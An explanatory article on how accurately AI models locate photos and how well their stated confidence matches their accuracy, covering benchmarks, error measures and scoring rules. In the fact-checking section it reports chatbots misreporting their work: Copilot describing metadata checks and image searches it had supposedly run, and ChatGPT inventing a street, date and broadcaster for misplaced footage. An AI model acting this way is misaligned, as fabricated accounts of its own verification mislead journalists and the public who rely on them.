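# Overconfidence and calibration when AI models estimate where and when a photo was taken

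## How a model answers the question of where a photo was taken

Image geolocation means using only the contents of a photo to work out where it was taken. Investigators have long done this by eye, as have players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a random street scene and mark its location on a map. General-purpose AI chatbots now do it on request for almost any photo. People who read the chatbots' answers need to know how accurate they are and whether the confidence expressed in them matches that accuracy. Researchers call this match calibration.

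In the summer of 2025, Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from publicly available images and data, asked a range of AI models where a photo was taken. The photo showed a hotel on the shoreline at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. According to *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, Bellingcat's account as reposted by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, many of the models relied on the wheel and answered Scheveningen, another Dutch resort, whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier. Two versions of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, answered with a beach in France. Only Google's AI Mode named Noordwijk. All of these replies named a single place in the same form, even when the place was in the wrong country.

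### What the model has to go on

The models that answer this question are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and reply in text. An image encoder turns the photo into a series of numbers. A language model takes in those numbers along with the question and writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model doesn't need a map, though some chatbots also search the web before they answer. It also doesn't need to be trained specifically for the task. James Hays, whose team at Georgia Tech compared models with expert players, told the university's news service that the models are surprisingly good at it "right out of the box".

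People and models use much the same clues. In Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs*, Radu Casapu, the reigning GeoGuessr world champion, explains how he located one road scene. A white house with a red hipped roof suggests Spain or Portugal. Trees that look like eucalyptus narrow this to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts are flat and wide, as they often are in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly chooses Galicia. He starts with roads and electricity poles, which tend to stay the same across a country, and turns to plants and buildings once he knows the country.

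*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sorted the reasoning that models wrote before each guess into twelve kinds of clue. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, most often cited roads, street layout, architecture and vegetation. Signs and written language helped both models and people most, while vegetation was hard to use well. Jay and colleagues point out that written reasoning is an imperfect record of what drove the guess. Human players also depend on text. They score well in Germany, France and Japan, where street signs carry a distinctive language, according to *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* (2025).

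Photos vary enormously in how much evidence of location they contain. Popular Science's *What to remove from photos before posting online* reports a test in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all placed a view of the Strand in London. Given an empty stretch of Russian road, with only trees and road markings as clues, all three named the country but nothing more specific, which is about as precise as the evidence allowed.

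### Why coordinates carry no error bar

Most tests require the model to give a point estimate, which is a single answer with no range attached. Geobench is a typical example. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, its prompt encourages the model to look for visual clues, then requires a latitude, a longitude and a country in a fixed format.

Coordinates look more exact than a place name, which is misleading when a model produces them. Jay and colleagues label one of their test images, a street in Badalona, Spain, as 41.44959, 2.24541. The fifth decimal of a latitude corresponds to about one metre on the ground. A surveyor uses five decimals to show how precise a measurement is, but a vision-language model can produce them just as easily when the clues in a photo narrow the location only to a continent, because they are part of the usual format for coordinates.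 The model does compute a probability for each token, but this is the probability of the next piece of text and does not translate directly into kilometres.

Software built only for geolocation often works differently. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) divided the world into cells that follow administrative borders and trained a model to give every cell a probability. If a photo could be from Portugal or Galicia, the model can give weight to both, and the system keeps that uncertainty until it picks one point in the last step. A chatbot's written coordinates contain only the final point. A tool built around a chatbot model can add an estimate of uncertainty. Geo-Sleuth, an open-source program, attaches an error radius and a confidence rating to its coordinates, though the radius has to be tested to see whether it is accurate.

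### Questions without a list of answers

"Where was this taken?" is an open-ended perception question, meaning a question about an image with no list of answers to choose from. Other examples are when a photo was taken, how many objects it shows, how tall something is and which species it is. Multiple-choice questions are far easier to grade. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, each answer is either right or wrong, and a model can give the options probabilities that sum to one.

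When a question comes without answer options, someone has to decide which answers count as right. For the Noordwijk photo, Scheveningen is the wrong town but the right province and country, and it is a much better answer than France. Similarly, an answer can get a species wrong but its genus right. Errors in counts, heights and years can be measured in units, just as errors in location can be measured in kilometres.

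Grading often ignores how close a wrong answer was. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models that could turn, zoom and walk through Street View scenes. Besides asking for coordinates, it asked for the name of the street, city, state or country, and had the models find, read or count objects that were out of sight at the start. An answer counted only if it exactly matched an accepted one, so a count of 11 where the truth was 12 scored no better than a count of 40. The best models reached 62.5% on naming places and 35.0% on finding objects, though the second figure depends heavily on navigation as well as sight.

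### Measuring a miss

For coordinates the basic quantity is the error distance: the distance over the Earth's surface between the estimated and the true location. With latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, longitudes λ₁ and λ₂, and the Earth's radius r (about 6,371 km), the usual haversine formula gives

d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) ).

The distances between a model's guesses and the true locations can be summarized in several ways. The mean is the worst guide to a typical guess. If nine guesses are each 20 km off and the tenth is 9,000 km off, the median error is 20 km and the mean is 918 km. Real results show the same pattern. For o1, the most accurate model that Jay and colleagues tested, the median error was 183 km and the mean was 681 km, a gap they attribute to guesses that were completely wrong. (o1 dates from 2024, and newer models do better.) The median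 has the opposite fault, because it would stay at 20 km in the example however far off the tenth guess was.

A third measure is accuracy within a radius, the share of guesses that fall within a chosen distance of the true location. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) lists the usual radii and the geographic level for each.

The fourth is the GeoGuessr score. The game does not publish its rule, but Haas and colleagues reverse-engineered it, and researchers now use it widely:

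score = 5000 × exp(−d/1492.7), with d in kilometres.

A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and the score halves with about every 1,035 km of error. The distance constant in the scoring formula is roughly a tenth of the diagonal of the game's world map. Because a guess can lose at most 5,000 points, a few guesses on the wrong continent distort an average score much less than an average distance. However, the score barely distinguishes between guesses that are all close to the true location.

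| Error distance | Customary level | GeoGuessr score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | street | 4,997 |
| 25 km | city | 4,917 |
| 200 km | region | 4,373 |
| 750 km | country | 3,025 |
| 2,500 km | continent | 937 |

A guess that is 5 km off scores only 15 points less than one that is 500 m off. A player would not notice the difference in score, but the extra distance would matter to someone trying to establish which building is on fire.

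### How accurate models are in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a test in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*. Its researchers took 6,000 photos with precise location tags from a Flickr collection, balanced them by continent and hid the tags. The models had no search or other tools.

| Model | Median error | Guesses within 1 km |
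|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 385 km | 16.7% |

These results are strong, but even the best model missed by more than a kilometre on over three quarters of the photos. In the last two rows, Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have median errors within a kilometre of each other, yet Kimi K3 lands within 1 km far more often, so one summary number is not enough to compare models. The test also left out photos for which "I cannot tell" would have been the right reply, because Anthropic removed those it judged impossible to locate, such as extreme close-ups.

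Anthropic concluded that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos. It had no human results on these photos, so the comparison is with GeoGuessr players. Across 458 duels, Haas and colleagues found median errors of 151 km for players in the Champion Division (the top 0.01%), 174 km for the Master Division and 1,714 km for the Gold Division. Those players could look around and move through Street View scenes, whereas the models got a single still image from a more varied collection. Some of these differences favour the players and others favour the models, and the figures don't show how a champion would score on the Flickr set.

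PIGEON, a system that Haas and colleagues built only for geolocation, won all six of its matches against a leading professional on the same scenes. General-purpose models did worse than the best people in two tests that gave both the same scenes. Georgia Tech reports that in its test, which included GPT-5 and Gemini, expert players reached 96% accuracy and the best model 90%. Mao and colleagues used 42 rounds from GeoGuessr's world championship finals. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, while the better of the two finalists' guesses averaged 4,770. That comparison is uneven, since the finalists had a map but only a minute, and taking the better of two guesses raises the human score. Neither study tested the Mythos models, so Anthropic's claim may still hold. Models are far more accurate than people with little or no GeoGuessr practice. The volunteers whom Jay and colleagues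 recruited had a median error of 3,737 km.

Bellingcat took up Anthropic's claim directly. In October 2026 Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, gave each model 52 photos that had never appeared online and asked for one set of coordinates. Unpublished photos matter because a model may have met a public one in training, together with its caption. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, note that such tests are rare. (Anthropic ran a smaller check of its own, on photos newer than its models' training data, and found a similar spread of results.)

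Postma and Ramalho scored the answers twice. The GeoGuessr score measured whether a model found the general area. To measure precision over the last few kilometres, they devised a Mean Log Score, from 0 to 100, in which any tenfold reduction in error counts the same, whether from 50 km to 5 km or from 5 km to 500 m. Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed over half the photos within 25 km of the true location. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 within 1 km, but none was close to perfect at finding the exact spot.

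The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In November 2026, fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) tested six tools on ten private photos (*明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？*, 2026). ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km but missed three of the ten photos by more than 25 km. On total GeoGuessr points, it finished behind two tools that were less exact but more consistent. Gemini mistook an easy Los Angeles street scene, with a legible bus stop sign, for Japan. The fact-checkers warn that ten photos and a single run prove little about which tool is better.

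Anthropic's figures and Bellingcat's two scores all depend only on the location a model gives, so a model gets the same result whether it writes "certainly" or "at a guess" before its coordinates. Mao and colleagues use a program that extracts the first valid latitude and longitude from the reply, and nothing else in the reply affects the coordinate score. They also allowed the answer "I do not know", which earns zero. Any guess earns more than zero, so a model always scores higher by guessing than by declining.

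Some models still declined to answer, which lowered their scores. On the 80 coordinate tasks that Mao and colleagues selected, xAI's Grok 4.3 averaged 1,547 points because it abstained on about two thirds of them. On the rest it averaged 4,419, higher than the 4,221 of GPT-5.4, which answered every time. Grok 4.3 may have done better because it answered only the easier scenes, but recognizing which scenes are easy is a useful skill, and the overall average counts abstentions as failures. Refusals were rare in Bellingcat's test, which asked for one set of coordinates. The commercial tool GeoSeer declined four photos and Mistral's model declined one.

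### Who pays for false precision

An investigator can use a rough location if it is presented as rough, but a pin on a map looks the same whether it is correct or 5 km off. Postma and Ramalho stress the difference between an error of 500 m and one of 5 km because Bellingcat's reputation depends on the exact locations it publishes, and because a wrong location in military use can get people killed.

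Journalists face this problem when they check where a news photo was taken. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten published press photos and asked for the place, date and source of each. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that 14 of 280 answers were right on all three. The models are now old, and the task was harder than finding the location alone, which was the part they did best. Grok read "Venice Beach" on a passer-by's shirt in a photo of the 2024 Valencia floods and placed the scene in Venice, Italy. Given a photo from an earthquake in Myanmar, Microsoft's Copilot produced a report describing metadata checks and image searches it had supposedly run. It placed the shot at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow and gave an exact date and a photographer's name.

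Members of the public are more exposed to wrong answers because they ask chatbots such questions while news is breaking and have no routine for checking the replies. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking several chatbots about claims it was about to publish on, and it counted 39 major errors in five months. Grok mistook footage of a blaze close to Glasgow Central, a Scottish railway station, for Iranian missiles hitting Tel Aviv. ChatGPT named a street in Tel Aviv, an exact date in October 2024 and the Israeli broadcaster that had supposedly posted the footage first.

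OpenAI and Google dispute how widely these results apply. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the footage itself. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its current service got the same claims right. These are fair points about how often such errors happen, but they don't help a person who receives one, because the wrong answer gives a street, a date and a broadcaster, the same kinds of details that a careful check would have found.

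## What it means for a location estimate to be calibrated

A reader should be able to use a confidence figure to judge how far to trust an answer. Suppose a chatbot looks at a photo of a riverside street and replies, "I am 80% sure it is Porto." The 80% could refer to the country, the city, or the photo having been taken within 25 km of its map pin, and nobody can check the figure without knowing which. If the street is in Vila Nova de Gaia, a separate city across the river from Porto, the country is right and the pin is within 25 km, but the city is wrong. If the street is in Lisbon, only the country is right.

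People also misread the percentages in weather forecasts. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that rain follows on 3 out of 10 days with weather conditions like today's. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose this reading, but in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the confusion to a missing reference class, the set of cases that the percentage counts. They also describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five patients in ten would have one, but many of his patients thought he meant 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

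Requests for a model's confidence also often fail to specify which event the confidence refers to. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) uses a typical prompt, which requests an answer and a confidence score and gives "80%" as an example. That is clear enough for a multiple-choice question, but for a location the score could refer to getting the country right or the city right, which have very different probabilities. In the tests by Jay and colleagues, o1 got the country right for 84.5% of photos and the city right for 14.2%. If it had given 80% confidence for every answer, it would have been slightly underconfident about countries and overconfident by about 66 percentage points about cities.

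One solution is to fix a distance first. *Leveraging Selective Prediction for Reliable Image Geolocation* (Panagiotopoulos, Kordopatis-Zilos and Papadopoulos, 2021) uses a model that, like PIGEON, gives each cell on a world map a probability. The confidence at a distance d is the sum of the probabilities of all cells within d of the most probable one. The same photo therefore has one confidence for 1 km, another for 25 km, and so on up to 2,500 km. Confidence can't fall as the distance grows, so a chatbot that gives 80% for "within 25 km" and 70% for "within 200 km" contradicts itself.

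### Calibration and how to measure it

Once the event is fixed, calibration has an exact definition. Among all the answers to which a model gives confidence p, a share p should be right. For the event "within 25 km", this means

Pr(error distance ≤ 25 km | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p that the model uses.

A single photo can't show whether a model is calibrated. If the model is 80% confident in a location and the photo turns out to be from somewhere else, the 80% may still have been sound, because about one in five such guesses should be wrong. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace the idea of calibration to weather forecasting and reprint a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after eight of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so these forecasts were slightly too low.

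The same method works for photos. In the invented figures below, a model has located 100 photos and assigned each estimate one of three levels of confidence that it is within 25 km of the true location.

| Stated confidence | Photos | Within 25 km | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 36 | 72% | 18 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 40% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 5 points |

The model is overconfident in the top two groups and slightly underconfident in the last. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of photos:

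ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of photos in group m and N is the total. Here that gives 0.5 × 18 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 13 points. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

The ECE depends on how the analyst groups the photos. If all 100 go into one group, the average confidence is 74% and the accuracy is 63%, so the ECE falls to 11 points, because underconfidence on the hard photos cancels some of the overconfidence on the easy ones. If the groups are narrow, each contains too few photos to measure accuracy reliably. With 9 right out of 20, the accuracy has a standard error of about 11 points, so the 5-point gap in the last row could easily be due to chance. The 18-point gap in the first row is nearly three standard errors and probably isn't due to chance. Silva Filho and colleagues prefer to call the measure the *estimated* calibration error,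 since it always comes from a limited sample.

Calibration matters most when someone has to act on a model's confidence. Suppose an editor considers publishing a wrong location four times as bad as holding back a right one. Silva Filho and colleagues explain a standard rule under which she should publish only when the probability of being right is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. With the model in the table, she would publish the locations of all 50 photos marked 90%, and 14 of those locations would be wrong. If the model's confidence for that group had been 72%, she would have held them all back.

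### Discrimination and precision

A model can be calibrated without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model in the example had stated 63% for every photo, its ECE would be zero, because 63 of its 100 answers were right, but the editor couldn't tell which answers to check first. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that anyone can reach a zero ECE by always stating the overall accuracy, so they advise against relying on ECE alone.

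The constant 63% lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence figure to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect separation. The model in the table scores 62%. Relabelling its three groups as 72%, 60% and 45% would reduce the ECE from 13 points to zero, but the AUROC would stay at 62% because the order of the answers would not change.

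Discrimination is useful even when the absolute confidence figures are unreliable. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues ranked photos by their confidence measure and had the system answer only above a cutoff. On a standard set of 3,000 photos, its accuracy within 25 km rose from 27.8% to 70.5%, but it answered for only about 31% of them. They call this 31% "coverage", a term that in most statistical work means how often a stated range contains the true value. The method depends only on ranking likelier answers higher, so it would have worked equally well if every confidence figure had been twice as high as it should be.

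Calibration is also separate from precision, which is how small an area the answer names. A model that answers every photo with "on Earth, 100%" is perfectly calibrated because it is always right. But it has no wrong answers for its confidence to distinguish from right ones, and its answers are useless. "In Europe, 95%" can also be calibrated and is only a little more useful, so a calibration figure for locations should be reported with the size of the area it refers to.

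Statisticians usually call the narrowness of a forecast its sharpness. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) argues that a forecaster should make predictions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. It shows why with a simulated weather series in which each day's value depends partly on that day's conditions and partly on chance. One forecaster knows the day's conditions. Another ignores them and issues the same long-run average distribution every day. Over 10,000 days, both pass the standard calibration check, but the second forecaster's 90% range is about 1.4 times as wide as the first's, and it is equally wide on easy and hard days. The equivalent for photos would be a model that ignores the image and always reports the geographic distribution of the whole collection.

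### What a single pin can express

When a photo has two good candidate locations, the best place for a single pin depends on how the pin is scored. Suppose the clues fit two towns equally well and the towns are 600 km apart. The model can place its pin on either town or somewhere between them. Under the GeoGuessr formula given earlier, a pin on one of the towns has an expected score of

½ × 5000 + ½ × 5000 × exp(−600/1492.7) = 2500 + 1673 ≈ 4,173 points.

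A pin at the midpoint is 300 km off whichever town is right, and it scores

5000 × exp(−300/1492.7) ≈ 4,090 points.

The GeoGuessr score favours naming a town, however far apart the candidate towns are, because the formula deducts more points for the first few hundred kilometres of error than for the next few hundred. Other measures favour different answers.

| Measure | Pin on one town | Pin at the midpoint |
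|---|---|---|
| Expected GeoGuessr score | 4,173 | 4,090 |
| Mean error distance | 300 km | 300 km |
| Mean squared error | 180,000 km² | 90,000 km² |
| Chance of being within 25 km | 50% | 0% |

If a photo is equally likely to have been taken in either of two towns 600 km apart, the midpoint gives the lowest expected squared error, because squaring penalises one large miss more than two misses of half the size. That midpoint may be a lake or a bare hillside that nobody would name as the answer. Minimising mean distance doesn't single out any point on the line between the towns, since the average is 300 km at all of them.

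A request for a model's "best guess" is incomplete, because the best guess depends on how errors are scored. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) demonstrates this with a simulated asset price that swings widely. A statistician who knows how the price is generated forecasts its true expected value each day, while a pessimist always says 0.05 and an optimist always says 5. The statistician wins easily under squared error. But the pessimist narrowly beats her under absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist wins under relative error (the miss as a fraction of the forecast). The expected value is the best forecast under squared error, but not under the other two scores. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a point forecast should either announce the score in advance or name the quantity wanted, such as the mean or the median.

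Many photos in geolocation tests are ambiguous in this way. Dufour, Picard and colleagues (2024), in *Around the World in 80 Timesteps*, give the example of a scene that could be in Ireland or New Zealand. They built a model that gives a probability for every point on Earth. For a photo taken inside an American football stadium, it produced separate peaks around several large cities with well-known teams. A setting called guidance concentrates the probability around the likeliest places. Stronger guidance improved the GeoGuessr score of the model's single-point guesses but made its probabilities a worse match for where photos really came from, because the less likely candidates disappeared. Tuning a model for better single-point scores can evidently make it overconfident. They ended up using strong guidance for single-point guesses and none for distributions.

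Adding a confidence figure to the pin solves only part of the problem. In the two-town case, "the first town, 50%" is perfectly calibrated, but the reader can't tell whether the other 50% lies in one other town, where a single phone call might settle the question, or is spread across a continent.

### Scoring a stated confidence

Under some scoring rules, a forecaster can improve its expected score by overstating its confidence. Suppose a model judges that it has a 70% chance of being within 25 km, and its penalty is the absolute difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If it states 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it claims certainty, its expected penalty falls to 0.3.

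A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster can't improve its expected score by reporting something other than what it believes, and strictly proper if any other report makes the expected score worse. The best-known example for a named event is the Brier score, which squares the gap:

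Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score works out as

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p equals q. In the 70% case, honesty gives an expected score of 0.21. Stating 50% gives 0.25 and claiming certainty gives 0.30. (Brier's original version also counts the squared gap for the event not happening, so some publications report figures twice as large.)

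Accuracy can't replace a measure of calibration because it gives the same credit for a right answer at 55% confidence as at 99%. In Gneiting and Raftery's terms, it is proper but not strictly proper, which means that reporting honest confidence gives a model the best expected score, but exaggerating that confidence doesn't lower the score.

The Brier score can also be split into a part that measures calibration and a part that measures how well the confidence levels separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The 100 invented photos illustrate this split.

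| Confidence stated | ECE | AUROC | Calibration part | Remainder | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 40% (original) | 13 points | 62% | 0.020 | 0.222 | 0.242 |
| 72%, 60%, 45% (corrected) | 0 | 62% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 63% for every photo | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.233 | 0.233 |

The three rows differ only in the confidence given to the same answers. The original figures contain some information about which answers are right, but they score worse than assigning 63% confidence to every answer, because the overconfidence worsens the score more than the information improves it. Correcting the figures keeps the information and gives the best score of the three.

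A low Brier score doesn't prove that a model is well calibrated. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) warns that a complex model can achieve a low loss mainly by being accurate, and that different proper scores can rank the same models differently. Scores also depend on the test photos. A model tested on landmarks will beat one tested on forest tracks on almost any score. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same cases.

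The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calculates that a wrong answer given with 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 on the Brier score, close to the maximum of 1, but 4.6 on the log score. For a wrong answer given with 100% confidence, the log score penalty is infinite.

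### Scoring a region

The log score also works for a forecast that spreads its probability over a map. The score then depends on the probability density at the true location, meaning the probability per square kilometre. A forecaster can raise that density by drawing a smaller region, but if the photo was taken outside the region, the density at the true location will be tiny.

Suppose two forecasts for the same set of photos use circles with the same centre. Forecast A puts 80% of its probability within 25 km of the centre, while forecast B puts 80% within 500 km. Each spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the rest of the globe, and the true location is always inside B's circle. A's circle covers about 1,960 km², B's covers about 785,000 km² and the Earth's surface is about 510 million km². Each probability divided by its area gives a density, and the score is the natural logarithm of the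 density at the true location. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

| Case | Calculation | Density per km² | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, location inside its circle | 0.8 / 1,960 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | −7.81 |
| A, location outside its circle | 0.2 / 510 million | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −21.66 |
| B, location inside its circle | 0.8 / 785,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | −13.80 |

When A's circle contains the location, A beats B by 5.99. When it doesn't, A loses by 7.86. If A's circle contains the location in a share q of cases, A has the better average only when

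5.99 × q > 7.86 × (1 − q), which means q > 7.86 / 13.85 ≈ 0.57.

A therefore wins only if its small circle is right more than about 57% of the time. It wins at its claimed rate of 80%, with an average of −10.58 against −13.80, but loses at 50%.

A can be overconfident by up to 23 points and still outscore B because its circle is 400 times smaller, and the log score rewards that precision. B is underconfident, since it claims 80% for a circle that always contains the true location. If A's circle is right 57% of the time, a third forecast could put 57% inside it and the other 43% in the rest of B's circle. That forecast would average −10.84, about 3 better than either of them. A scores worse than this mainly because it spreads its last 20% over the entire planet, even though its misses are always within 500 km.

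The penalty can be severe in real systems. Dufour and colleagues scored several models on street-level photos using the log score with its sign reversed and averaged over the three dimensions of space, so that lower is better. Spreading the probability evenly over the whole Earth scores 1.22. A model whose distribution could have only one peak scored 10.13, far worse than the even spread, probably because its peak was often narrow and in the wrong place. A model that allowed several peaks scored 0.06. The single-peak model was better at placing pins, however, with an average GeoGuessr score of 2,776 against 1,746, so choosing between the two on pins alone would favor the model with the worse distribution.

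The log score does have a weakness for maps. It looks only at the density on the exact spot, so a forecast gets no credit for putting its probability in the next valley instead of on another continent. Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have long wanted scores that take distance into account, and they propose one called the energy score. In its simplest form, with lower being better, it is the average distance from the forecast's candidate locations to the true one, minus half the average distance between two candidates drawn at random from the forecast. (Their interval score, a relative of these rules for a range on a single scale, is the natural choice for dates.)

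For a single pin, the second part is zero, so the energy score is the error distance. In the two-town example, a pin on either town or at the midpoint has an expected score of 300 km. If a forecast gives each town 50%, its candidates are on average 300 km from the true location and 300 km from each other, so its score is 300 − 150 = 150 km. Naming both towns with their odds halves the penalty without any new information about the photo.

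## How stated confidence compares with accuracy

Most measurements of stated confidence come from visual questions that have nothing to do with location. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* has one of the widest sets, covering ten vision-language models from 2024 and 2025. Some, such as GPT-4.1, are instruction-tuned, which means they were trained mainly to follow requests. Others, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem in text before they answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini can also use the image while they reason, for instance by enlarging part of it. The researchers calculated each model's ECE from its stated confidence, using ten groups.

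The table gives results for five of the models on three of the tasks. Each cell shows accuracy, followed by ECE in percentage points.

| Model | Questions from many academic subjects | Facts about an image | Maths problems with diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% / 4.7 | 73.6% / 8.5 | 56.0% / 11.1 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% / 17.4 | 66.5% / 6.9 | 52.4% / 32.7 |
| o1 | 70.4% / 24.5 | 70.6% / 14.5 | 51.0% / 44.7 |
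| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% / 32.1 | 67.1% / 27.5 | 43.0% / 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% / 39.2 | 49.6% / 37.1 | 40.8% / 58.0 |

The factual questions are the closest of these tasks to naming a place. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were about equally accurate on them, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was four times as large. (For this task the ECE leaves out questions that a model declined.)

ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so it can't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The researchers also plotted confidence against accuracy for the maths problems, where most models were overconfident at a wide range of confidence levels. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For GPT-4.1, that sum is 96.5% on the maths problems and 97.1% on the academic questions. Its confidence therefore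 seems to have been almost the same on both, although its accuracy was 22 points lower on the maths problems.

o3 adjusted much more. On questions about videos, its accuracy was 74.6% when it had to perceive what a video showed and 41.7% when it had to apply the content to something new. Its ECE stayed below 10 points on both. Since the ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, o3's average confidence must have fallen by at least 16 points between the two tasks.

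The researchers conclude that reasoning with images improves calibration. They may be right, but only o3 and o4-mini could reason this way, and both come from one company and differ from the other models in many other ways. Reasoning in text alone had mixed effects. The reasoning version of Kimi-VL, an open model, had a lower ECE than the non-reasoning version on most tasks but a higher one on factual questions, 47.6 points against 42.1.

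Images seem to be part of the problem. In another test, models got the same content as a picture or as text, such as a mathematical function drawn as a graph or written as a formula. GPT-4.1's ECE was 21.6 points with pictures and 13.1 with text, and that of InternVL3 78B, another open model, was 41.2 with pictures and 19.8 with text. Models made more mistakes when they had to read the maths from a picture, and most of them evidently didn't lower their confidence enough to match. o3 was again the exception, with a lower ECE with pictures than with text.

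Newer open models are still poorly calibrated. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 42 points for Qwen3-VL models on visual benchmarks before any training to correct it. A lower ECE after such training should be interpreted with some care, because *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that the training reduced ECE without linking a model's confidence more closely to its reasoning. The link was weakest for the visual part of the reasoning.

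### Confidence about countries and seasons

In *TimeSpot*, Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues (2026) measured calibration on location and time together. They collected 1,455 photos from 80 countries in Asia, Europe and the Americas, avoiding landmarks and legible text so that models would have to rely on light, vegetation, buildings and terrain. For each photo, a model had to give the continent, country, climate zone, type of surroundings and coordinates, along with the season, month, local time and phase of day. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

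Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode had the best country accuracy, at 77.59%, and a mean error distance of 892.54 km. The results table and the definition of the measure show that this distance is a mean, not a median as stated in the paper's introduction, so it may be far above the typical error. Three researchers and master's students in the earth sciences took the same test and averaged 67.89% on countries, with a mean error of 1,040 km. Clock time was much harder for the models, none of which came within an hour of the true time on more than 34% of the photos.

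Wasi and colleagues published calibration figures for four models. Each cell again shows accuracy and then ECE in points.

| Model | Continent | Country | Season | Phase of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.5% / 2.1 | 77.3% / 5.4 | 50.9% / 4.1 | 41.9% / 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% / 4.2 | 49.1% / 8.5 | 47.1% / 6.3 | 31.6% / 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 77.9% / 7.6 | 58.3% / 12.5 | 44.5% / 8.9 | 36.8% / 7.2 |
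| Llama 3.2 90B | 78.1% / 9.8 | 53.5% / 14.2 | 45.2% / 11.0 | 33.9% / 9.5 |

These figures only partly support their reading that calibration gets worse as the question gets finer, with reliability declining from continent to phase of day. The ECE rises by three to five points from continent to country for every model. But season and phase of day have a lower ECE than country for all four models, and for Qwen and Llama, phase of day has a lower ECE than even continent. Calibration doesn't follow difficulty either, because all four models were least accurate on phase of day. There are no calibration figures for the most specific answers, which are the month, clock time and coordinates.

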